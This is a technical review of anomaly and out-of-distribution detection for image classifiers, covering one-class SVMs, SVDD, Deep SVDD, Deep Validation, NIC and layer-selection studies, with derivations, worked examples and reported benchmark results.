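A validator that keeps only images close to the training data may discard the corner cases the tester wants. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as an image that is highly improbable given the training data, so a filter that perfectly rejected low-probability images would remove every corner case.

DeepXplore often gave digits a grey background, but the validators had been trained only on images with black backgrounds. People judged 75 of these digits valid and 18 invalid. DAIV rejected 65 of the valid digits and accepted all 18 invalid ones, so it agreed with people on only 10 of the 93. DAIV and SelfOracle also each rejected all 46 of DeepJanus's black-and-white house numbers that people could read.

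Besides generating images of different weather, DeepRoad includes a validator that compares a frame's features with those of sunny training frames. At one threshold, the validator rejected all the real rainy frames, 85% of the real snowy ones and 21% of the sunny ones. Zhang and colleagues meant the validator to run in the car, where it makes sense to hand control back to the driver in weather that the network has never seen. If it were used to filter test images at that threshold, it would discard all of the real rainy photographs. Distance from the training data, which runtime monitors also use, measures how unfamiliar an image is, but testers want images that are unfamiliar and still recognisable.

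A tester can reduce the conflict by using such a score only to sort the images, so that people check the most distant ones first and no image is discarded automatically. Unrecognisable images are also worth keeping to test the monitor, which ought to reject them, because a camera with a dirty lens will produce some.

### Generated failures and failures from the field

Generating failures takes far less work than collecting them. To collect 100 examples of a condition that appears in one of every 10,000 pictures, a team needs about a million pictures. HyNeA could produce 100 misclassified pictures in under three hours of computing. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of generation, because people still have to check the generated pictures, and some will show something other than what was intended.

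Field images also need labels, but those labels are easier to trust. A truck lost in glare in one video frame may be clearly visible a second later, so an annotator can find out what was there. A generated image has no real scene behind it, so two people who disagree about what it shows have no way to settle the question.

A field photograph is also real by definition, whereas a generated image can pass Riccio and Tonella's test and still show something no camera will ever record. Generation can, however, isolate a cause, because it can produce the same face twice with only the eyebrows changed. A fleet of cars will almost never photograph such a pair, and this kind of comparison revealed what the two glasses detectors relied on.

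Coverage is harder to judge because a generator's training data has its own gaps. DeepRoad could generate snow only because Zhang and colleagues had first found real snow scenes on YouTube. Chen and colleagues start from generators trained on large general image collections, since one trained only on the classifier's own data would produce less variety. If neither the classifier's nor the generator's training data includes the side of a trailer, the search is unlikely to produce one, though a car on the road may encounter one any day. Field data can also show how often each condition occurs, unlike a search for errors.

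## How a one-class SVM learns what normal inputs look like

No set of generated corner cases will cover every condition a camera encounters in use. A monitor trained to separate normal images from generated failures would learn what those particular failures look like, so one trained on fog and tilt might accept images with glare. One-class methods avoid this by training only on normal examples and flagging inputs that differ too much from them. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that labelled anomalies often don't exist, and the few available seldom represent every way an input can be abnormal. It adds that even a few real anomalies can improve a detector considerably, so they are worth using when available.

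Tax and Duin (2001) point out that a one-class boundary has training examples only on the inside, unlike a two-class boundary, which has them on both sides, so the data do not show how tightly it should fit. A boundary around every possible image would cause no false alarms but would detect no anomalies. One-class methods therefore also try to keep the enclosed region small, which in effect assumes that anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere.

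### Separating the data from the origin

*Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection* (Schölkopf, Williamson et al., 2000) introduced the one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM). It revived Vapnik and Lerner's 1963 proposal to separate unlabelled points from the origin with a flat boundary. A flat boundary does not suit most data, and their method did not allow for outliers.

Let $x_1, \dots, x_n$ be the training examples, each a list of numbers such as pixel values or internal features. A function $\phi$ maps them into a space with many more dimensions, where a flat boundary can correspond to a curved one around the original points. The method only needs dot products between mapped points, and a kernel function supplies these without computing $\phi$. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

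$$k(x, y) = \phi(x) \cdot \phi(y) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - y \rVert^2}$$

The kernel equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as the distance between inputs grows. A larger $\gamma$ makes it fall faster.

Every mapped point has length 1 because $k(x, x) = 1$, and any two are less than 90 degrees apart because $k$ is always positive. A plane can therefore always separate the training points from the origin. An input very different from every training example has a kernel value near 0 with each of them, so it falls on the origin's side of the plane.

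The plane consists of the points $z$ with $w \cdot z = \rho$, and its distance from the origin is $\rho / \lVert w \rVert$. The one-class SVM makes this distance, the margin, as large as it can while leaving a few examples on the wrong side:

$$\min_{w, \rho, \xi} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2 - \rho + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \cdot \phi(x_i) \ge \rho - \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

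The slack variable $\xi_i$ measures how far example $i$ falls short of the plane. The parameter $\nu$, between 0 and 1, sets the penalty for falling short, and a small $\nu$ makes the penalty large.

### From the plane to a score

With a Gaussian kernel, $w$ has infinitely many coordinates, so software solves an equivalent problem, called the dual, with one unknown per training example. Give each constraint on the plane a multiplier $\alpha_i \ge 0$ and each constraint $\xi_i \ge 0$ a multiplier $\beta_i \ge 0$. Setting the derivatives of the resulting Lagrangian with respect to $w$, $\rho$ and $\xi_i$ to zero gives

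$$w = \sum_i \alpha_i \phi(x_i), \qquad \sum_i \alpha_i = 1, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{1}{\nu n} - \beta_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}$$

Substituting these back leaves the dual problem:

$$\min_{\alpha} \; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j) \quad \text{subject to} \quad 0 \le \alpha_i \le \frac{1}{\nu n}, \;\; \sum_i \alpha_i = 1$$

Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues (1999), in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, solve it by adjusting two weights at a time, since changing one alone would break the rule that they sum to 1. The score of a new input is then

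$$f(x) = \sum_i \alpha_i k(x_i, x) - \rho$$

The score is positive for inputs inside the learned region and negative for inputs outside it. A monitor that raises an alarm on high scores would use $-f$. Any example whose weight is strictly between 0 and the cap, $1/(\nu n)$, can be used to find $\rho$. It lies exactly on the boundary, so its weighted sum of kernel values equals $\rho$.

### What ν controls

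The examples with non-zero weights are called support vectors, and only they affect the score. An example well inside the boundary has weight 0, and an outlier, which lies outside the boundary, has the maximum weight.

Since the weights sum to 1 and each outlier has weight $1/(\nu n)$, there can be at most $\nu n$ outliers. Since no weight exceeds $1/(\nu n)$, at least $\nu n$ examples must have non-zero weights, which makes them support vectors. So $\nu$ is an upper bound on the share of outliers and a lower bound on the share of support vectors. With 1,000 training images and $\nu = 0.05$, at most 50 images lie outside the boundary and at least 50 are support vectors.

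In a small two-dimensional test by Schölkopf and colleagues, setting $\nu = 0.5$ gave 43% outliers and 54% support vectors, while $\nu = 0.1$ gave 3% outliers and 24% support vectors. Under mild conditions, both shares approach $\nu$ as the training set grows.

These bounds apply to the training examples, but $\nu$ can also approximate the false alarm rate on new data. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues trained a one-class SVM on thyroid patients' records, each with six measurements, and set $\nu$ to 0.15. On test records, the false alarm rate was 14.8%, and the SVM detected all of the about 28 patients with a disorder. How closely $\nu$ matches the false alarm rate depends on a suitable kernel width.

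### A worked example with two training points

Suppose that the training set has one feature and two examples, at 0 and 1, with $\gamma = 1$ and $\nu = 0.5$. The cap on each weight is $1/(0.5 \times 2) = 1$, so it has no effect. The kernel value between the two examples is $e^{-1} \approx 0.368$. By symmetry, the solution gives each example a weight of 0.5. Both lie on the boundary, so

$$\rho = 0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.368 \approx 0.684$$

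For new inputs at 0.5 and 3, the scores are

$$f(0.5) = 0.5\,e^{-0.25} + 0.5\,e^{-0.25} - 0.684 \approx +0.095$$

$$f(3) = 0.5\,e^{-9} + 0.5\,e^{-4} - 0.684 \approx -0.675$$

The learned region is the interval from 0 to 1. An input at 1.1 has a score of about −0.04. The table shows the effect of a wider or narrower kernel.

| $\gamma$ | $k(0, 1)$ | $\rho$ | $f(0.5)$ | $f(3)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
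| 0.1 (wide) | 0.905 | 0.952 | +0.023 | −0.414 |
| 1 | 0.368 | 0.684 | +0.095 | −0.675 |
| 10 (narrow) | 0.00005 | 0.500 | −0.418 | −0.500 |

With the narrow kernel, the midpoint scores almost as low as the distant input. The region has split into two pieces, one beside each training point and each less than a ten-thousandth wide. The midpoint's score turns negative once $\gamma$ exceeds about 2.44. Both training points still lie on the boundary, so the share of training outliers is zero, and you can't tell from that share that the detector would reject nearly every new input.

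Dividing $f(x)$ by the length of $w$ gives the signed distance from the mapped input to the plane. The length follows from the same kernel values:

$$\lVert w \rVert = \sqrt{\sum_{i,j} \alpha_i \alpha_j k(x_i, x_j)}$$

For $\gamma = 1$ it is about 0.827, so the two inputs lie at distances of +0.115 and −0.816. The division puts the scores of several SVMs on a common geometric scale without changing how each SVM ranks inputs. This helps a monitor that combines the scores, as *Deep Validation* does. These distances are in the mapped space, where no input can lie more than 0.827 beyond the plane on the origin's side. Inputs at 3 and 300 therefore get nearly the same score, and the SVM is poor at distinguishing strange inputs from extremely strange ones.

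### Spheres and densities

Tax and Duin's method, support vector data description (SVDD), encloses the mapped points in the smallest possible sphere instead of separating them from the origin. With centre $c$ and radius $R$, the problem is

$$\min_{R, c, \xi} \; R^2 + \frac{1}{\nu n}\sum_i \xi_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \phi(x_i) - c \rVert^2 \le R^2 + \xi_i, \;\; \xi_i \ge 0$$

With a Gaussian kernel, the two methods give the same boundary. Every mapped point has length 1, so

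$$\lVert \phi(x) - c \rVert^2 = 1 - 2\,c \cdot \phi(x) + \lVert c \rVert^2$$

and a point is close to $c$ exactly when its dot product with $c$ is large. The centre turns out to be the same weighted sum of training points as $w$. In the worked example with $\gamma = 1$, $R^2$ is about 0.32, and the squared distances from the centre are 0.13 for the input at 0.5 and 1.67 for the input at 3. Subtracting each from $R^2$ gives exactly twice the SVM's score.

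The one-class SVM is also related to kernel density estimation, which estimates how common inputs like $x$ are by averaging the kernel values between $x$ and all the training examples. If $\nu = 1$, each weight is capped at $1/n$, so every weight must equal $1/n$ for the weights to sum to 1. The score is then a density estimate, up to a constant factor, minus a threshold. At smaller values of $\nu$, many weights can be zero, so the detector can store fewer examples.

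Schölkopf and colleagues justify the one-class SVM with Vapnik's principle that one should not solve a more general problem than necessary. A detector with a fixed threshold needs only the contour that separates common inputs from rare ones, not a full density estimate of how common every kind of input is. This matters most in high dimensions, where the number of examples needed for an accurate density estimate grows exponentially with the number of features.

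### Why raw images are difficult

Schölkopf and colleagues tested the one-class SVM on small images of handwritten digits, adding the label to each image's pixel values so that mislabelled digits would stand out. Most of the 20 digits with the lowest scores were atypical or mislabelled. Larger and more varied images cause three problems for the method.

Distances between images become less informative as the number of dimensions grows. If every pixel is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the squared distance between two one-pixel images has a standard deviation larger than its mean. With 784 pixels, the standard deviation is only about 4% of the mean, so nearly all pairs of images are about equally far apart. The effect is milder in real photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of whether two images show the same kind of thing.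 Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues give the example of a white cat that is closer in pixel values to a dog than to other cats.

One-class SVMs also scale poorly to large training sets. The kernel matrix has an entry for every pair of training images, so 60,000 images produce 3.6 billion entries. Approximations can reduce this. The exact method also has to keep its support vectors after training and compare every new image with each one, which means at least 6,000 comparisons per image when $\nu = 0.1$.

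The developer has to choose the kernel width without examples of future failures. Normal images kept out of training can show that a kernel is too narrow, because the detector will reject many of them, but they can't show how many corner cases a wide kernel would miss. Published comparisons often avoid this problem by using some labelled anomalies. In the thyroid test, Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues chose the width using nine known cases. They also had to rescale the measurements to similar ranges, which raised the AUC on the validation data from 0.839 to 0.986. A developer could use generated corner cases to choose the width, but that width might suit only those kinds of corner case.

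### Learning the features and the boundary together

Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, replaced the kernel's fixed mapping with a neural network. Their method, Deep SVDD, trains the network to place normal images close to a fixed centre $c$:

$$\min_{W} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \phi(x_i; W) - c \rVert^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\ell} \lVert W^{\ell} \rVert_F^2$$

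Here $\phi(x; W)$ is the network's output, $W^{\ell}$ contains the weights of layer $\ell$, and the last term penalizes large weights. An image's anomaly score is its squared distance from $c$. A second version also learns a radius and uses $\nu$ as ordinary SVDD does, with similar bounds. Scoring an image requires one pass through the network and no stored training images. The computation for a pass through the training data grows linearly with the size of the data.

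The network can reduce the distances to zero by giving every image the same output, which Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues call hypersphere collapse. For example, a network with one weight and a constant, or bias, has the output $wx + b$. If $c = 2$, setting $w = 0$ and $b = 2$ places every input exactly at the centre, so the detector can't flag anything. Without the bias, training inputs of 1 and 2 can't both give an output of 2. Ignoring the penalty on large weights, the best weight is $w = 1.2$, which gives outputs of 1.2 and 2.4. An input of 10 then gives an output of 12 and an anomaly score of 100.

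Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues prove that three design choices make collapse possible:

- If training can also move the centre, the network can set all its weights to zero and the centre to the resulting output. They instead fix the centre at the average output for some training images before training starts.
- A bias in any hidden layer allows the solution in the example above, so they remove all biases.
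- An activation function with a non-zero upper or lower limit, such as the sigmoid, can reach nearly that limit for every input and so act as a bias. They recommend functions such as ReLU, which has no upper limit and a lower limit of zero.

These precautions rule out the collapsed solutions in the proofs, but they do not guarantee that the learned features respond to the changes that matter.

### How Deep SVDD compares in tests

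Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each test, one class was normal and the other nine were anomalous. The table shows the AUC averaged over the ten classes.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| One-class SVM | 0.913 | 0.648 |
| Kernel density estimation | 0.869 | 0.649 |
| Autoencoder | 0.897 | 0.594 |
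| Deep SVDD | 0.948 | 0.648 |

Deep SVDD clearly outperformed the one-class SVM on digits but only equalled it on photographs. The comparison slightly favoured the SVM because its kernel width was chosen using a tenth of the test images. The SVM did better on frogs, deer and trucks, perhaps because the pictures in each of these classes share an overall colour or layout, such as a truck between street and sky. A detector that relies on such regularities may flag a truck on grass and accept another vehicle on a street.

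They also trained detectors on 780 images of stop signs and tested them on 270 ordinary signs and 20 adversarial ones. The AUC was 0.803 for Deep SVDD, 0.791 for an autoencoder and 0.675 for the one-class SVM. With only 20 adversarial images, Deep SVDD's small lead over the autoencoder is weak evidence that it is the better detector. Deep SVDD also gave high anomaly scores to some ordinary signs that were badly cropped or seen from odd angles. These counted as false alarms in the test, but they might be corner cases that a runtime monitor should flag.

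The later comparison by Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues is more relevant to corner cases because it includes 15 kinds of corruption applied to MNIST digits. It also covers 15 sets of photographs of industrial products and materials, in which the anomalies are real defects. The table shows the AUC for SVDD with a kernel on raw pixels, for a deep one-class model and for an autoencoder.

| Test | SVDD on pixels | Deep one-class model | Autoencoder |
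|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1.000 | 0.137 | 1.000 |
| Fog | 0.923 | 0.174 | 1.000 |
| Motion blur | 0.502 | 0.707 | 0.951 |
| Rotation | 0.577 | 0.655 | 0.534 |
| Scaling | 0.365 | 0.798 | 0.404 |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 0.740 | 0.692 | 0.899 |
| Average of 15 industrial sets | 0.687 | 0.879 | 0.631 |

The deep model was by far the best of the three on industrial defects, but it failed badly on brightness and fog, two of the most ordinary corner cases. It usually rated a brightened digit as more normal than an unaltered one. Its training used only normal digits and did nothing to push brighter ones further from the centre. SVDD on pixels detected the brightness change perfectly, probably because brightening alters so many pixels at once.

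A high AUC can also depend on a chance feature of the test set. On photographs of wood, kernel density estimation had the highest AUC of the nine methods compared, 0.947. When Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues examined which pixels drove its scores, they found that the scores depended on the wood's grain rather than on defects such as stains. After they changed the kernel to reduce the grain's influence, the AUC fell to 0.87, which they consider a more realistic estimate.

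Another way to prevent collapse is to take features from a network already trained for another task, keep them fixed and fit only the boundary. For a runtime monitor, the image classifier's internal features are an obvious choice. There are usually fewer of them than pixels, and they already distinguish the classes. However, if the classifier has learned to ignore brightness, its features may not reflect a change in brightness, and the monitor could miss it.

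## Deep Validation: one-class SVMs at every layer

In *Deep Validation*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2019) fitted one-class SVMs to the internal features of every layer of a trained classifier. They based the approach on input validation in ordinary software, where a booking program rejects 31 February because its specification defines which dates exist. A neural network has no written specification. According to the blog AISecPaperShare's notes on the paper, this is because the network learns the rules that each layer applies, and those rules are spread over millions of parameters that are nearly impossible to translate. Wu and colleagues therefore use the training data as the specification. An input counts as valid if its features at each layer resemble those of training images with the same label.

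### How the detector works

The developer prepares the detector before the classifier goes into use:

1. Run the training images through the network, leave out those that it misclassifies, and save the features from every layer.
2. Group the features by class and layer.
3. Fit one one-class SVM to each group.

Ten classes and three layers require 30 SVMs, while 1,000 classes and 16 layers would require 16,000. Each class has its own SVM at each layer because images of different classes produce different patterns of activation in the network. A single boundary around ten clusters of features might also enclose the gaps between them, where an image with features of two classes could fall. Separating the classes also reduces computation. With 60,000 images in ten equal classes, the ten kernel matrices for a layer have 360 million entries in total, compared with 3.6 billion for a single matrix.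 However, a class with few training images gets a less reliable boundary.

In operation, the monitor takes the predicted class $\hat{y}$ and uses only the SVMs for that class. Let $g_{\ell,\hat{y}}$ be the signed distance from the boundary at layer $\ell$, which is positive for features inside the learned region. The monitor reverses its sign to get a discrepancy and adds the discrepancies over all $L$ layers:

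$$d_\ell(x) = -g_{\ell,\hat{y}}(h_\ell), \qquad D(x) = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} d_\ell(x)$$

It raises an alarm if $D(x)$ exceeds a threshold $t$.

The correct class is unknown at runtime, so the monitor can only check whether the image's features fit the predicted class. This helps detect wrong labels. If fog causes a network to label a stop sign as a speed-limit sign, the monitor compares the image's features with those of speed-limit signs. Features that still resemble a stop sign's are evidence of an error, but a monitor that compared them with every class might accept them.

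### An invented example

Suppose that a network for road signs has three layers and the monitor's threshold is 0.1. The signed distances in this table are invented.

| Image | Predicted label | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear stop sign | Stop | +0.12 | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.31 |
| Stop sign in fog | Speed limit | −0.40 | −0.15 | +0.05 | 0.50 |
| Red poster | Stop | +0.08 | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0.27 |
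| Stop sign behind a branch | Yield | +0.15 | +0.12 | −0.20 | −0.07 |

For the foggy sign, the discrepancies are 0.40, 0.15 and −0.05, which add up to 0.50. The monitor accepts the clear sign and flags the foggy sign and the poster. It misses the sign behind the branch, because the normal features in the first two layers cancel the abnormal ones in the third.

The geometry of the SVM affects how easily this happens. With a Gaussian kernel, each layer's distance from the boundary is limited on both sides. In the earlier SVM example with training points at 0 and 1, an input can lie at most 0.827 outside the boundary and at most 0.173 inside it. If every layer had those limits and the threshold were zero, one layer with completely unfamiliar features could outweigh four with perfectly typical ones, but not five. In a network with dozens of layers, the sum could therefore hide a problem in a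 single layer.

### Why an image can look normal at one layer and abnormal at another

Fog lowers the contrast of edges throughout an image, so it should change the features in early layers. Later layers may largely undo the change, because training rewards a network for producing similar final features for all stop signs, whatever the light. The red poster has the opposite pattern, because its edges and colours are ordinary and only their combination is unusual.

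Early layers can also help detect confident mistakes. The final features determine the predicted label, so a misclassified image may have final features that are typical of the wrong class. Any sign of the error would then have to come from earlier layers.

*Layer Adaptive Deep Neural Networks for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) measured such differences. They fitted a one-class SVM to each of 13 layers of VGG-16, using all classes together, and tested them on five sets of unfamiliar images. For the network trained on CIFAR-10, the last two SVMs caught most of the unfamiliar images from LSUN (a collection of scenes) and Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes). The first seven caught most of the house numbers, textures and plain-coloured images. The early SVMs responded more to colour and texture, and the late ones more to objects and scenes.

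The table shows the AUC of some of the 13 SVMs on all five sets combined. The last row uses the highest score from any layer.

| Layer | Network trained on CIFAR-10 | Network trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.602 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.837 |
| 9 | 0.660 | 0.724 |
| 12 | 0.892 | 0.378 |
| 13 | 0.916 | 0.735 |
| Highest score | 0.937 | 0.853 |

Layer 12 was one of the best layers in the first network and worse than chance in the second, although both have the same design. A developer can't assume that a layer that worked well in one network will work well in another.

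### Adding the scores or taking the highest

Wang and colleagues take the highest layer score instead of adding the scores as Deep Validation does. In the invented example, the highest discrepancies are −0.09, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.20, so the same threshold of 0.1 would catch the sign behind the branch as well. But one unusual layer is enough to cause a false alarm. If each of 13 layers flagged 5% of normal images independently, the monitor would flag 49% of them. Layers in a real network aren't independent, so the rate would be lower, but the threshold still has to be stricter than for a single layer.

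Wang and colleagues also sum the scores to measure disagreement between layers. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the sum averaged −0.16 for familiar images and 0.02 for house numbers. It was negative for 99.78% of familiar images, so a threshold of zero would raise false alarms on only 0.22% of them. But the average for house numbers is so close to zero that this threshold would probably miss many of them. They give no AUC for the sum, so we can't tell from their experiments which rule is better.

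Their method partly solves the problem of choosing the kernel width without examples of failures. It generates artificial outliers from training examples at the edge of the data and uses them to choose the width. It also retrains the classifier together with the SVMs, whereas Deep Validation fits its SVMs to an already trained network.

Using the highest score wasn't always better than using the classifier's softmax confidence. For the VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10, the highest score had an average AUC of 0.940 over the five sets, against 0.899 for confidence. On LSUN's scenes, however, confidence did better for five of the six networks tested, with the largest gap for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-100 (0.756 against 0.653). Much of the method's advantage came from the simpler images. For the VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-100, it scored 0.967 on plain-coloured images, against 0.627 for confidence.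 That could matter in practice, since a covered lens produces a nearly plain image, but it is little evidence of how well the method would detect an unfamiliar object in an ordinary street.

### Testing a detector on home-made corner cases

Wu and colleagues tested Deep Validation on three image datasets, using transformed images that made the classifier fail as corner cases. AISecPaperShare's notes cover the design but leave the results blank, so this report cannot give the AUC on each dataset, the comparison with other detectors or any results on adversarial examples.

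A one-class detector never trains on such failures, but a tester who uses them to choose the kernel width or the layers can still bias the evaluation in its favour.

A larger problem is that the search determines the mix of failures in the test set. Suppose that a classifier mislabels 100 of 1,000 photographs when they are tilted by 10 degrees and 800 of them when they are tilted by 40 degrees. A detector that catches every failure at 40 degrees and none at 10 has a recall of 89% on this test set. If 10-degree tilts are 20 times as common as 40-degree tilts in use, there will be 2,000 failures at 10 degrees for every 800 at 40, and the recall will be 29%. The test set gives the higher figure because it contains far too many steep tilts.

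The AUC also depends on the choice of normal images. If they are all untransformed, a detector can get a perfect AUC by flagging every tilted photograph, including ones the classifier labels correctly. A harder test would compare failures with correctly labelled images under the same transformation. Neither comparison covers novel classes. Photographs from the field, or failures generated by another team with different transformations, would better test how the detector handles conditions its makers didn't think of.

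### One SVM at one layer

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Neural Networks Using an Early-Layer Output*, Abdelzad, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) use a single one-class SVM for the whole network. They argue that the last layers suit it poorly because training separates the classes into clusters there, and unfamiliar images can fall between them. In a suitable earlier layer, the familiar images form one cluster with the unfamiliar ones around it. Deep Validation handles the separate clusters by giving each class its own boundary, while Abdelzad and colleagues look for a layer where one boundary is enough.

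One-class SVMs work better with fewer features, so they reduce each channel of a convolutional layer, which is a grid of numbers produced by one learned filter, to the average of its absolute values:

$$q_k = \frac{1}{w \times h}\sum_{i=1}^{w}\sum_{j=1}^{h} \lvert f_{ijk} \rvert$$

Averaging each channel reduces a layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 numbers from 65,536 features to 64. It also discards all information about position, so a feature in the wrong part of the picture looks the same as one in the right part.

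To choose the layer, they fit an SVM with $\nu = 0.001$ to each one and test it on familiar images and one set of unfamiliar images. They set the threshold so that the SVM accepts 95% of the familiar images, then pick the layer with the lowest error, counting both groups equally. The choice of layer therefore depends on the unfamiliar images, although the SVM never trains on them.

With CIFAR-10 as the training set, the procedure picked the second convolutional layer of VGG-16 and the thirteenth residual layer of a 44-layer ResNet. With CIFAR-100, it picked the first pooling layer and the ninth residual layer. A ResNet of that depth normally has 21 residual blocks, so the thirteenth is not early. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, the procedure picked the same layer with each of four sets of unfamiliar images, which Abdelzad and colleagues take as evidence that the choice of set doesn't matter much.

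However, Wang and colleagues found that the best layer in their VGG-16 network trained on CIFAR-10 was the fifth for house numbers and the last for LSUN's scenes. They also retested the single-layer method and got much weaker results. The table gives the AUC for VGG-16 in both studies, with softmax confidence for comparison.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Confidence, original | Single layer, original | Confidence, retest | Single layer, retest |
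|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.876 | 0.959 | 0.857 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.902 | 0.982 | 0.863 | 0.880 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.891 | 0.973 | 0.911 | 0.917 |
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 0.740 | 0.911 | 0.771 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 0.737 | 0.954 | 0.730 | 0.751 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.719 | 0.925 | 0.754 | 0.784 |

The results for confidence hardly changed between the studies, but most of the single layer's advantage disappeared. One likely reason is that the researchers shrank the images differently. According to Wang and colleagues, earlier studies, including the original one, often used linear interpolation, which leaves severe artefacts that make unfamiliar images easy to detect. Wang and colleagues used a more sophisticated method. An early layer that responds to fine texture may have been detecting the artefacts rather than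 the unfamiliar content.

The choice of layer may explain the drop on house numbers. Wang and colleagues chose the layer using a set of scenes, and a layer that suits scenes may not suit digits. Resizing probably doesn't explain the drop, since house-number images normally come at the right size.

Even the original results looked weaker at a practical threshold. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, the detector had an AUC of 0.911 but missed 52% of unfamiliar images at the threshold that accepted 95% of familiar ones. Slightly altering each image to raise the classifier's confidence before running the detector reduced the miss rate to 22%, but Abdelzad and colleagues used a fifth of the unfamiliar images to tune the size of the alteration. None of these tests covered fog or tilt, so they provide little evidence of how the method handles covariate shift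 when the classes stay the same.

### NIC and the path from layer to layer

*NIC* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also fits one-class SVMs to every layer, but to detect adversarial examples. The name stands for neural-network invariant checking; in software, an invariant is a condition that should always hold while a program runs. NIC's value invariants describe the normal features of each layer, as Deep Validation's SVMs do, but without separating the classes. Its provenance invariants describe how activity in one layer normally leads to activity in the next.

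Fitting an SVM to the complete features of two layers would be impractical, since one layer in the tests had 802,816 neurons. NIC therefore reduces each layer to a list of class probabilities:

1. Cut the network off after one layer, keep its weights fixed, and train a new softmax layer on top to predict the class.
2. Do the same for the next layer.
3. Run the training images through both shortened networks and join each image's two lists of probabilities.
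4. Fit a one-class SVM to the joined lists.

With ten classes, each joined list has 20 numbers. Another one-class SVM combines the results from all layers and pairs of layers into one decision. A network with 16 layers therefore needs 32 SVMs in total, regardless of the number of classes.

An attacker had altered one face-recognition network so that a small pattern in any photograph made it recognise a particular actor. When the pattern was added to a photograph of another actor, the shortened network at layer 17 gave the correct actor a probability of 0.87, while the one at layer 18 gave the attacker's choice 0.93. High confidence in either actor would be normal on its own, but the pair of outputs reveals an abnormally sudden switch between them.

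Ma and colleagues tested 11 attacks on 13 networks, with 100 adversarial images for each attack they ran on a network.

| Dataset | Adversarial images detected | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 2.5–3.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91–100% | 3.8–4.2% |
| ImageNet | 89–100% | 7.2–15.9% |

The false alarm rates on ImageNet are too high for most monitors. One of the VGG-19 tests had a rate of 15.2%. If 100 of every 10,000 images were bad, only about 6% of its alarms would be correct, even if it caught all 100 bad images. Checking an image added 3 to 9% to the running time on the two smaller datasets and 18 to 28% on ImageNet.

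Three of the 11 attacks are closer to corner cases, because they alter images as DeepXplore does, by changing the lighting or adding dirt spots or small rectangles. NIC detected all of these images. On VGG-19, the value invariants alone detected every lighting change but only 43% of the images with dirt spots, while the provenance invariants alone detected 95% of the lighting changes and 97% of the images with dirt spots. A few dark spots may barely change the distribution of features in any one layer but still disturb the path from layer to layer, which Deep Validation doesn't check directly.

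Feature squeezing, which compares the predictions before and after smoothing the image or reducing its colours, caught only 40% of the lighting changes. This fits the expectation that detectors looking for fragile predictions do poorly on natural changes. But DeepXplore doesn't limit the total change in brightness, so some of the lighting images may have been extreme enough for NIC to detect easily.

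The choice of kernel had a large effect on detection. On one digit classifier, a Gaussian kernel caught every adversarial image. Depending on the attack, a polynomial kernel caught 79 to 99% of them and a linear kernel caught 8 to 93%.

An attacker who knew about NIC and could change the images without the usual limits succeeded 97% of the time on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The search took about 420 seconds per image with one detector, compared with one second without it, and many of the resulting images were unrecognisable. This weakness matters less for corner cases than NIC's false alarms do.

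### Choosing layers since 2025

More recent work mostly still uses several layers but often replaces the SVM with something simpler. In *Prototype Fusion*, Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026) use the average features of each class at several layers. This resembles Deep Validation with one point per class and layer instead of a learned boundary, so the monitor stores and compares far less. They report that intermediate layers are as informative as the layer before the output, and that their method improves AUC by up to 4.41% and reduces the false positive rate by 13.58%.

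Kibinda-Moukengue, Baussard and Beauseroy (2025), in *DNN Layers Features Reduction for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also argue for checking every layer, since each contributes differently. Other results suggest being more selective. *Layer Selection in VLMs for Zero-Shot OOD Detection via Multi-Resolution Entropy Estimation* (2026) added layers one at a time in two vision-language models for medical images. AUC kept rising in one model but eventually fell in the other.

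One well-chosen layer may be enough. *Leveraging Intermediate Representations for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues that certain hidden layers, each used alone, can detect unfamiliar inputs better than the final layer, though it also tests a combination of hidden layers.

A layer that works well for classifying shifted images may work poorly for detecting the shift. *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization* (2025) found that intermediate layers are less sensitive to distribution shift than the layer before the output, and often give better predictions on shifted images. If fog barely changes a layer's features, a classifier can still use them, but a monitor at that layer will have difficulty detecting the fog.

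One-class models are still in use. Maboudou-Tchao, Senaratne and colleagues train a network for its usual task, fix its weights and fit support vector data description to one selected hidden layer. They test the method on simulated shifts, for both regression and classification networks.

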